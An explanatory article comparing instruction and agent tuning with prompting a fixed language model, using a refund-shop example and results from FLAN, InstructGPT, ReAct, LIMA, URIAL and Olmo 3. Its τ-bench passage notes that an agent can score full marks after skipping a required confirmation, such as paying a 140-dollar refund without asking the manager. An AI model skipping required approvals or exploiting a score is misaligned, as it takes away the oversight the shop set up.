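# Instruction tuning and agent tuning compared with prompting a fixed language model

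## Changing the weights or changing the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer who wants a finished model to behave differently can train it further, which changes the weights, or change its input text, which leaves them as they are. Further training is called tuning, or fine-tuning, and changing the input text is called prompting.

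Suppose a shop wants a model to handle refunds, and the model must ask a manager before paying out more than 100 dollars. Let θ be the model's weights, x the customer's request and y the model's answer. Let c be the rest of the context, meaning everything else the model reads before it answers, such as instructions, examples and tool results. The model is a probability distribution p_θ(y | c, x) over possible answers. Tuning changes θ and prompting changes c. Both move probability from some answers to others, so nobody can tell from a single correct refund whether tuning or prompting produced it.

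### How training moves the weights

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, adjusts the weights θ until the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in a vast body of text. A model with no other training is called a base model. Given a customer's complaint, a base model may well continue with a second complaint, because one complaint often follows another on web forums.

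Supervised tuning keeps the same objective and changes the text. The developer collects requests with the answers that the model ought to give, and training minimises the negative log-probability of those answers:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum includes only the tokens of the answer. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, writes this as a mask that multiplies each answer token's term by 1 and each input token's term by 0. The model takes the customer's words as input but isn't trained to generate them. Suppose a customer wants a $140 refund, the correct next step is to ask the manager, and the model assigns that step a probability of 0.2. The loss on that step is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, which is about 0.1 when the probability reaches 0.9.

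The mask is a convention, and some researchers disagree with it. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes including the instruction's tokens in the loss as well. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee and Bhatia (2025) tried different weights for prompt and answer tokens on five models and found that the standard loss often produced models that performed worse and were less robust to changes in the prompt's wording.

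Instruction tuning trains a model on many kinds of request, each paired with a response. Agent tuning trains it on records of multi-step work with tools, or has it practise such work and scores its attempts.

Reinforcement learning trains a model through practice, using scores instead of example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, called rollouts, and each is scored. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to imitate human preferences, or from a fixed rule, such as whether a sum is correct. In the common group-based version, the update makes attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Over many rounds, this raises the expected score, E[R(y)], for answers y drawn from p_θ(y | c, x). *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes supervised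 tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the usual order today.

The shop would have to choose its score carefully. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on serving simulated retail and airline customers, and scores them mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn full marks after skipping a confirmation that the policy requires. A refund score built the same way would reward an agent for paying out 140 dollars without asking the manager, as long as the manager would have agreed.

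Tuning every weight takes a great deal of hardware. Even a model with 7 billion weights can need over 100 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026). Many developers therefore use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

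Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank r of 8, full tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA adjusts 65,536. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trained parameters than full tuning and a third of the memory use, with no added delay when the model answers. It is still unclear whether the small correction is always enough. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites evidence that LoRA performs as well as full tuning in reinforcement learning even at minimal ranks, while *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) argues that some parts of a network need full updates for complex reasoning. LoRA saves memory, but it is still a form of tuning, so the shop must still produce the training transcripts.

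### What a prompt can do to a fixed model

A fixed model keeps the same weights while its prompt changes. The developer's main tool is the system prompt, which gives standing instructions at the start of the context. The shop's refund rule fits on one line there: "Ask a manager for approval before issuing any refund above 100 dollars."

The developer can also put examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model zero-shot (an instruction and no examples), one-shot (one example) and few-shot (as many examples as fit in the context, typically 10 to 100). Scores rose with the number of examples, although the weights did not change. Changing a model's behaviour through text in the context, without training, is called in-context learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes it as a way to activate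 knowledge from pretraining and lists several competing theories of how it works, including Bayesian inference and a hidden form of gradient descent.

In-context learning does not change θ, so the agent follows the rule with the next customer only if the line is in the prompt again, and the shop pays for the line at every call. This cost is negligible for one sentence but can be significant for a full policy. In τ-bench, input text made up 95.9% of the running cost of an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-4o, mostly because of the long system prompt.

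To measure how much the policy text matters, Yao and colleagues removed it from the system prompt. In the retail shop, gpt-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, since most of the rules there were close to common sense. On the airline, which has its own baggage allowances and fare conditions, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A limit of exactly 100 dollars is like the baggage allowances, in that a model could not guess it from general knowledge. The weaker gpt-3.5-turbo barely changed on the airline (10.8% to 9.6%), presumably because it could not apply the rules even when the prompt included them. Both models and their scores are long out of date, but with any model, a prompt can only draw on abilities that the weights already hold.

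### The agent loop

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. The standard form comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompts the model to repeat steps of thought, action and observation. The action is a command to a tool, and the observation is what the tool returns. A thought is text that the model adds to its context. It changes nothing in the outside world, but the next action depends on it.

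In the shop, a customer asks for a refund on a coat. The agent writes the thought that it needs the price, and its action is to look up the order. The observation is that the coat cost 140 dollars and was delivered last week. In its next thought, the agent notes that 140 dollars is above the limit, and its action is to message the manager. The manager approves, and the agent issues the refund and messages the customer to close the case. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations is called a trajectory. Throughout the trajectory, θ stays fixed while c grows, partly with text that no developer wrote.

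The paper also includes an early comparison of prompting and training, with mixed results. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a base model from Google, two worked examples per prompt. With their best set of prompts, the model solved 71% of the games. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, solved 37%. But BUTLER was a far smaller network, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of model size. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the examples always came from the same class of problem as the test question, and a real user could not count on having such examples.

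The comparison on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, is cleaner because all the models come from one family. ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights. Tuning these models on 3,000 successful trajectories generated by ReAct prompting made ReAct the best of the four methods, and the tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. The small models had to be trained on a routine that the large model could pick up from a few examples.

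### When the limit rises to 150 dollars

If the shop now raises the limit and the rule is in the system prompt, somebody changes one number and the new limit applies from the next conversation. But the old limit may remain in a handbook page that the agent can search, or in a worked example where a 120-dollar refund goes to the manager. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent builds a support agent from a company's documents and updates it as policies change. Some of the test tickets check whether a new threshold has replaced the old one. Across 15,571 conversations, most failures happened when the support agent already had the rule it needed. So the shop can correct the text quickly, but it still has to test whether the agent follows it.

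Training the same rule into the weights starts with several hundred transcripts, say 600, none of which has to state the rule. In some, the agent refunds 30 or 80 dollars at once. In others, it asks the manager about a refund of 130 or 400 dollars and waits. Many of the amounts should be close to the limit, such as 99 or 101 dollars. Otherwise, the model may learn another habit that fits the examples equally well, such as asking about anything that looks expensive.

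If the shop raises the limit to 150 dollars, part of this set becomes wrong. The actions are still correct for refunds up to 100 dollars and for those above 150, but every transcript in between now demonstrates a mistake. Every thought that mentions the 100-dollar limit is also wrong, and the cases near the limit are clustered around 100 dollars instead of 150. The shop must rewrite those transcripts, retrain the model, test the new weights and replace the old ones. How often it can afford to do this depends on how often its rules change and how many customers it serves.

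The shop might instead keep the tuned model and add the new limit to its prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*. They trained the open model Qwen3-32B on trajectories that obeyed an artificial company policy, with a short identifier in place of the policy's text. On the policies with the most deeply nested conditions, the model succeeded at a rate of 0.01 after training on 1,000 trajectories and 0.36 after 30,000. Without this training, but with the policy's text in its prompt, it reached 0.53. When the researchers then used the prompt to replace the policy with a different one, the tuned model scored between 0 and 0.02, while the prompted model again scored 0.53.

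A single threshold is far easier to learn than those policies, so the shop's few hundred transcripts could still be enough. The substitution result is more worrying. The training trajectories never included a policy, which probably explains why the tuned model ignored the one it was given. Prompting does not always work better than training, however. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, scored only 0.01 on the same policies with the text in its prompt and 0.52 after training.

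Other training methods leave the model better able to follow rules that are revised after training. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first on sequences that included the policy text, then on worked answers, and then by reinforcement learning with the policy included in the context for some of the rollouts. Given revised rules in the prompt, their best version answered 59% of the questions on text-only policies correctly, compared with 13% for the model without this training.

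The shop could also train for the change in advance by putting the rule into the prompt of every training transcript and varying the limit between transcripts, so that the model has to read the number to act correctly. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with a live agent for food-delivery customers. The agent gets its business rules from the input, and its training mixes past failures from several versions of the policy, each judged by the version in force at the time. Over five rounds of this training, the share of conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the company had been using.

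GPT-5.4 was given only a prompt, while the company's own model had both special training and a prompt. Most comparisons in this field likewise test a prompted model, p_θ(y | c, x), against one that is both tuned and prompted, p_θ′(y | c′, x). Even Liu and colleagues, who set out to remove the policy from the prompt, kept a general instruction and the identifier in it. When the tuned model does better, the result therefore shows what training adds to a prompt, but seldom how well training would work without one.

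The fixed model in the comparison has usually been tuned too. PaLM-540B and the original GPT-3 were base models, but since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, the models that people prompt have nearly always been through instruction tuning. The shop's one line about 100 dollars works as well as it does because somebody else has already paid to train the model to follow instructions.

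## Instruction tuning in FLAN and InstructGPT

Tuning a model on instructions before customers prompt it goes back to two projects, FLAN at Google in 2021 and InstructGPT at OpenAI in 2022. Both models are obsolete, and developers have since changed most details of both training methods. The experiments are still useful because the researchers compared their tuned models with a prompted base model, GPT-3.

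### FLAN and its rewritten datasets

GPT-3 often did much worse with an instruction alone than with examples in the prompt. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that this was because an instruction alone looks too little like pretraining text. They tested whether tuning could make a model do well without the examples.

Writing a large new training set would have been expensive, so Wei and colleagues took 62 public datasets from language research and rewrote their examples as requests. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. In natural language inference, for example, the datasets contain pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other. A template turns each pair into a question, such as whether the second sentence is true if the first one is, followed by the permitted answers. Up to three of the ten templates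 reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment instead of the sentiment of a given review. They then tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights, on a mixture of the rewritten datasets.

The FLAN paper tested its model on unfamiliar tasks by grouping the datasets into twelve clusters by task type and excluding the whole cluster being tested from training. The model tested on natural language inference was trained on translation, sentiment and other tasks, but not on any inference datasets. Its training also excluded paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar. Some earlier studies had counted a task as new if only that particular dataset was missing from training.

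When neither model had examples in its prompt, FLAN outscored GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. FLAN without examples also outscored GPT-3 with examples on 10 datasets. These counts use the template that worked best for FLAN on separate development data, so FLAN's results include some prompt selection.

GPT-3 and FLAN also differ in their pretraining, which makes LaMDA-PT the better control. In French-to-English translation, LaMDA-PT's score rose from 7.2 without examples to 34.7 with five, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. That nearly matched the 35.5 that FLAN scored without examples. On the second round of ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult inference questions, LaMDA-PT's accuracy fell from 39.9% without examples to 37.5% with five, while FLAN reached 43.9%. Random guessing gives 33.3%. The LaMDA-PT tests used prompts that other researchers had optimised for GPT-3,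 so a better prompt might have narrowed the difference.

Instruction tuning did little for tasks that resemble pretraining, such as choosing the end of an unfinished sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks of roughly this kind. Tuning also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues guessed that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, but later work got good results from much smaller models, so the problem does not apply to small models in general.

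### The three stages of InstructGPT

Most of FLAN's datasets came with reference answers. A customer who asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm about a career has no such answer in mind, but can tell a good reply from a bad one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built their training around such judgements in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and worked mainly with requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test page.

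In the first stage, the contractors wrote example answers to only about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on these answers with the ordinary supervised loss. The loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of the model kept rising, so the researchers made 16 passes. How well a model predicts the contractors' exact words is evidently a poor guide to how much people like its answers.

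The second stage produced a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner y_w and a loser y_l. The reward model is itself a language model, here with 6 billion weights, whose last layer gives a single number r(x, y) instead of probabilities for the next token. Its loss on one pair is

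−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. Suppose the refund shop's customer asks where the money is, and the reward model gives 1.2 to a reply that explains the delay and 0.2 to a curt one. The difference of 1 amounts to a prediction that a contractor will prefer the explanation with probability 0.73. If the contractor does, the loss is about 0.31. If the contractor prefers the curt reply, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards closer together or reverses their order.

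Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' rankings and tested them on other contractors' rankings. The models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. Pairs of contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so a better reward model could not have been much more accurate.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without any human answers. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the weights to increase

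E[ r(x, y) − β log( p_θ(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ]

Here p_SFT is the model from the first stage. The second term penalizes drifting away from it, with β set to 0.02. The reward model only imitates the contractors' rankings, so it can be wrong about answers unlike any they ranked. Without the penalty, training may lead the model to produce such answers often.

### Tuned GPT-3 against prompted GPT-3

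In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two models have the same architecture, so tuning more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size, at least on the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers were sending.

The results at equal size are more useful for choosing between tuning and prompting. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons, and in 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions. The reward model's formula treats preferences as log-odds, and on that scale 85% is 1.73 and 71% is 0.90. If people's preferences follow this formula, the prompt closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and its tuned version.

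Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good opening text for the prompt, and they used the text that the reward model scored highest. A longer search might have reduced the 71% further. The test requests may also have favoured the tuned model, since they came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with plain GPT-3 on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

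Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on roughly a million of FLAN's examples. The contractors rated this model about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, which had taken two people an hour each, and they preferred InstructGPT to it 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this result to the choice of tasks. Classification and question answering, which dominate the public datasets, made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

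InstructGPT's tuning also increased the effect of instructions in the prompt. On a test that scores the toxicity of a model's continuations, GPT-3 scored 0.231 and InstructGPT 0.234 without an instruction. With an instruction to be polite and respectful, GPT-3 scored 0.233 and InstructGPT 0.196. With an instruction to be biased and offensive, GPT-3 scored 0.285 and InstructGPT 0.400. The training had prioritized helpfulness to the user, and the tuned model followed users' requests more closely, including requests for offensive text.

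Instruction tuning took little computation compared with pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. InstructGPT's supervised stage took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining total. OpenAI also had to pay the contractors. FLAN's tuning likewise took fewer than 2% as many training steps as its base model's pretraining. OpenAI could spread the expense of tuning over every customer who later prompted the model, whereas a shop that tunes a model on its own refund rule cannot.

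### Losses on public benchmarks

Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuning made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored with no examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions on a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
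| DROP, counting and arithmetic on a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible ending | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Their remedy, shown in the last column, was to keep training the model on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, with eight times as many pretraining examples as scored answers. This adds a term γ·E[log p_θ(x)] to the objective, where x is now a piece of that text and γ sets the term's weight. Performance recovered completely on HellaSwag and mostly on SQuADv2 and translation, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before. The version known as InstructGPT includes this mixing.

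A stronger penalty on drift did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to a hundred times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the benchmark losses remained and the reward fell sharply. Measuring drift from the original GPT-3 instead of the first-stage model gave similar results. Apparently, preserving skills that customers' requests never used required training on the old data itself, and staying close to the old model's behaviour on those requests was not enough. Developers who tune repeatedly face this kind of forgetting in each round.

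The DROP score hardly recovered in the table, but with a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and the final InstructGPT 33.3, a difference of 2 points instead of 12. The tuned model probably still had most of the missing ability in its weights and needed the examples to show what sort of answer the test required.

### Whether the models had learned to follow instructions

Higher scores on unfamiliar tasks may mean that a model has learned to follow instructions, or only that it has learned something simpler, such as answering with one of the permitted labels instead of continuing the text. Wei and colleagues tested this by tuning versions of FLAN without instructions. Averaged over four held-out clusters, the normal version scored 55.2, a version trained on bare inputs and outputs scored 37.3, and a version given the dataset's name in place of instructions, in both training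 and testing, scored 47.0.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They used a collection of 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks, in which each input contains a definition of the task, one or two worked examples and the question. Their main model was a version of Google's T5 with 770 million weights. In one experiment, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to the list of possible labels and deleted the definitions of tasks that require free text. Models trained and tested on these reduced inputs did almost as well as those given full definitions.

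Another experiment kept the definitions but replaced the worked examples in the training data with misleading ones, which had the right format but a wrong answer. With 50 or fewer training instances per task, this made almost no difference to results on the test tasks. With 200 or more, the models trained with correct examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng's comparison with random guessing is harder to dispute. Before tuning, T5 gave a valid label on only 27% of the classification questions, and its accuracy was 12.8%. Tuning on a single instance per task raised the share of valid labels to 97% and accuracy to 43%. A program that picks a valid label at random gets 42.6%, so the whole gain could have come from learning the format. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model had learned more than the format. T0, another tuned model, went from 34.0% to 51.3% on these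 questions without further training when Kung and Peng restricted its output to valid labels.

The experiments with altered instructions are weaker evidence than they look, because a model could have worked out the task from the parts left intact. Inputs without definitions still contained two correct examples, and inputs with wrong examples still contained the definition. FLAN's tests without instructions had no examples, which may be why scores dropped much further there. The models also differed greatly in size, and Kung and Peng tested none with more than 7 billion weights.

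Their conclusion applies to FLAN, T0 and similar models, which were tuned on a fixed list of research tasks and tested on tasks outside the list. It does not cover InstructGPT, which was trained on open-ended requests and human preferences, and whose weights OpenAI never released. Kung and Peng did test Alpaca, a small open model tuned on varied requests with answers from an OpenAI model. Removing the definitions at test time lowered its classification score by only about 3 points, but lowered its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8. This suggests that Alpaca was using the definitions, at least when it had no list of labels to choose from.

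Contractors found that InstructGPT respected explicit constraints, such as a maximum length, more often than GPT-3 did. It could also answer questions about computer code and follow requests in French, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. The evidence for these abilities is anecdotal, because the researchers picked the prompts to illustrate them. They also reported failures, such as InstructGPT accepting the premise and offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It had learned to answer questions as put, and its training had included few with a false premise.

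### What remains of the recipe

The leading companies now say little about how they tune their models, so the best-documented recipes are open ones. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for a family of 7- and 32-billion-weight models from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining, these models go through supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in that order. This sequence follows the outline of InstructGPT, but the contents of every stage have changed.

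The demonstrations now come largely from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, reports about 2.2 million examples in the supervised set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational model. Some of the answers come from several OpenAI models. The examples include tool calls, which InstructGPT's data did not. A sister model, Olmo 3 Think, is trained on examples with long written reasoning before the answer.

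At the preference stage, Olmo 3 has no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on pairs of better and worse answers:

−log σ( β log[p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here p_ref is the model before this stage of training. The formula is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of r(x, y), so the loss falls when the preferred answer's probability rises, relative to p_ref, by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. The conversational model was trained on about 260,000 such pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model instead of a contractor.

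In their reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues rely heavily on rewards that a program can verify by a fixed rule, though they also include general chat. Verifiable rewards are much harder to exploit than InstructGPT's reward model, which was trained to imitate the judgments of 40 contractors. Ettinger and colleagues train the 7-billion-parameter Think model on about 105,000 prompts with a group-based method like those described earlier, and they drop the penalty InstructGPT needed to limit drift from its starting model.

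The training stages have kept their names, but much else has changed. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, the previous generation, already had supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in the same order. Yet on the 2025 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct scored 0.9%, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of the same size with extended reinforcement learning, scored 78.1%. The base models also differ, so tuning does not explain the whole gap. The order of the stages also varies between developers. Apertus 1.5, another open model, has reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a further alignment stage. Some developers are adding on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and is corrected using a teacher model's probabilities. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda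 for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the recipes that combine it with reinforcement learning.

Tuning also takes a larger share of training than it did for InstructGPT. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, with about 47 days for pretraining and 9 for the three later stages. These figures measure elapsed time and include repeated runs to find good settings, so they are only roughly comparable with InstructGPT's 2% of computation. They exclude the extended training for version 3.1, which came afterwards.

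Perhaps the most important addition for comparisons with prompting comes before any of these stages. Between pretraining and tuning, Olmo 3 goes through midtraining, where it still learns to predict the next token, but on 100 billion tokens of selected text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in that text. So even the base model for RL-Zero, a branch of the family that goes straight to reinforcement learning without supervised tuning or DPO, has already seen requests with answers. GPT-3 had no such preparation in 2020. A researcher who prompts a recent base model to behave like an assistant may therefore be drawing on instruction data that the developer included for that purpose.

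## Prompting an untuned model to act as an assistant

A few-shot prompt closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Other researchers have asked how much more a better prompt could improve a base model. If a prompt could do everything tuning does, developers would need tuning only to save space in the context.

### Fourteen conversations in the context

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's base models a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, 4,600 words in all. In each conversation, a polite and accurate assistant helps somebody with a task. After these examples, the most likely continuation of a new question is another helpful answer. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without optimising it for any test. The prompt had no examples of the assistant refusing dangerous requests, but the prompted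 models still often avoided harmful behaviour.

The benefits grew with model size. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python functions and made the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, slightly better. Most of the prompt's fourteen conversations may have been unnecessary. When contractors compared models given the full prompt with models given only one conversation, they preferred the shorter prompt 44% of the time at 13 billion weights and 47% at 52 billion. The contractors never saw a model without a prompt, because it would hardly have kept to a dialogue format.

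The full prompt filled most of the models' context of 8,192 tokens. Tuning a model on the fourteen conversations would free that space, but the model would learn something different. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, whereas a model tuned on the list learns that texts look like this list, so it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text.

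Their solution was context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as the original model behaves with it. Let p₀ be the original model, C the fixed prompt and X a piece of text from a large collection. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Suppose a customer complains to the refund shop, and the original model, with the prompt, gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of the reply. The model in training, without the prompt, gives it 0.3. If all other tokens count as one, the loss at this position is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. It falls to zero when the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 without having read the prompt.

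This training needs no human-written answers because the prompted model supplies the targets. Askell and colleagues ran their largest model, with the prompt, over a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions. They stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each position and trained models of every size to match them. The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. Contractors preferred the prompted versions about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that distillation loses some of the prompt's benefit. As with other training, distillation has to be repeated before an edit to the prompt takes effect.

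### The case that tuning teaches style

The prompt's success suggests that pretraining had already taught the models most of what an assistant needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means tuning a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which formats to use with people.

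This combines a claim about style, that a few examples are enough to make a model's answers look like an assistant's, with a claim about ability, that tuning adds very little to what the model can do. Neither covers reliability, meaning how consistently a model does what it is able to do, for instance late in a conversation or with a hostile user.

Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis by tuning LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on only 1,000 examples and without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and wikiHow, and wrote or edited the other 250. They made the questions as varied as possible but kept the answers to one style. Crowd workers compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback,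 and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples.

That is good evidence for the style claim. It is weaker evidence about ability, because the test prompts came from the researchers and a Reddit forum, and people judged which answer they preferred. It also doesn't show that prompting is enough, since training on 1,000 examples still changes the weights.

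Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further by leaving the model's weights unchanged. They first measured how much tuning had changed the choice of each token. They had a tuned Llama-2 model answer 1,000 requests, and at every position they checked how the base version ranked the token the tuned model chose. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and were concentrated near the start of the answer.

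These percentages understate the effect of tuning, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. Once an answer begins with "Thank you for asking! The", those words largely determine how the base model continues. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to a weak chess program that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves, though the other 5% could still be very hard to find.

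Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test with a fixed prompt called URIAL, which has 1,011 tokens and consists of general instructions and three worked examples. The example answers restate the question in a friendly way, list numbered points and end with a summary. In one example, the question is about torturing a friend who stole money, and the answer expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ideas.

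They scored the answers from 1 to 5, using GPT-4 as the judge for most of the test. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with only a template, 3.18 with a few plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for Meta's tuned version. On two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions, with 4.63 against 4.44 on Mistral-7B and 4.74 against 4.67 on Llama-2-70B. The large improvement over plain examples fits the style claim, although URIAL also added the general instructions.

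### URIAL on stronger models

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine base models. One was GPT-4-Base, the untuned version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave the researchers access to. They used MT-Bench, an established test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. The table gives five of the nine pairs.

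| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on the first answer for only two of the nine models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. Averaged over both answers, the tuned version scored higher for every model, with GPT-4-Base at 6.50 and GPT-4 at 8.99. From Llama-2-70B to GPT-4-Base, the first-answer score rose by only 0.35 with URIAL, but by 1.59 with tuning. URIAL's early wins were therefore probably due in part to weak tuning in the models it was compared with. The judge was a GPT-4 model, which may have helped GPT-4,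 but the gap was similar for the Llama-3 models.

Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings for choosing tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition. Under these settings, a newer Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues instead sampled tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, the base model did badly even with URIAL. The tuned version scored about the same under every setting.

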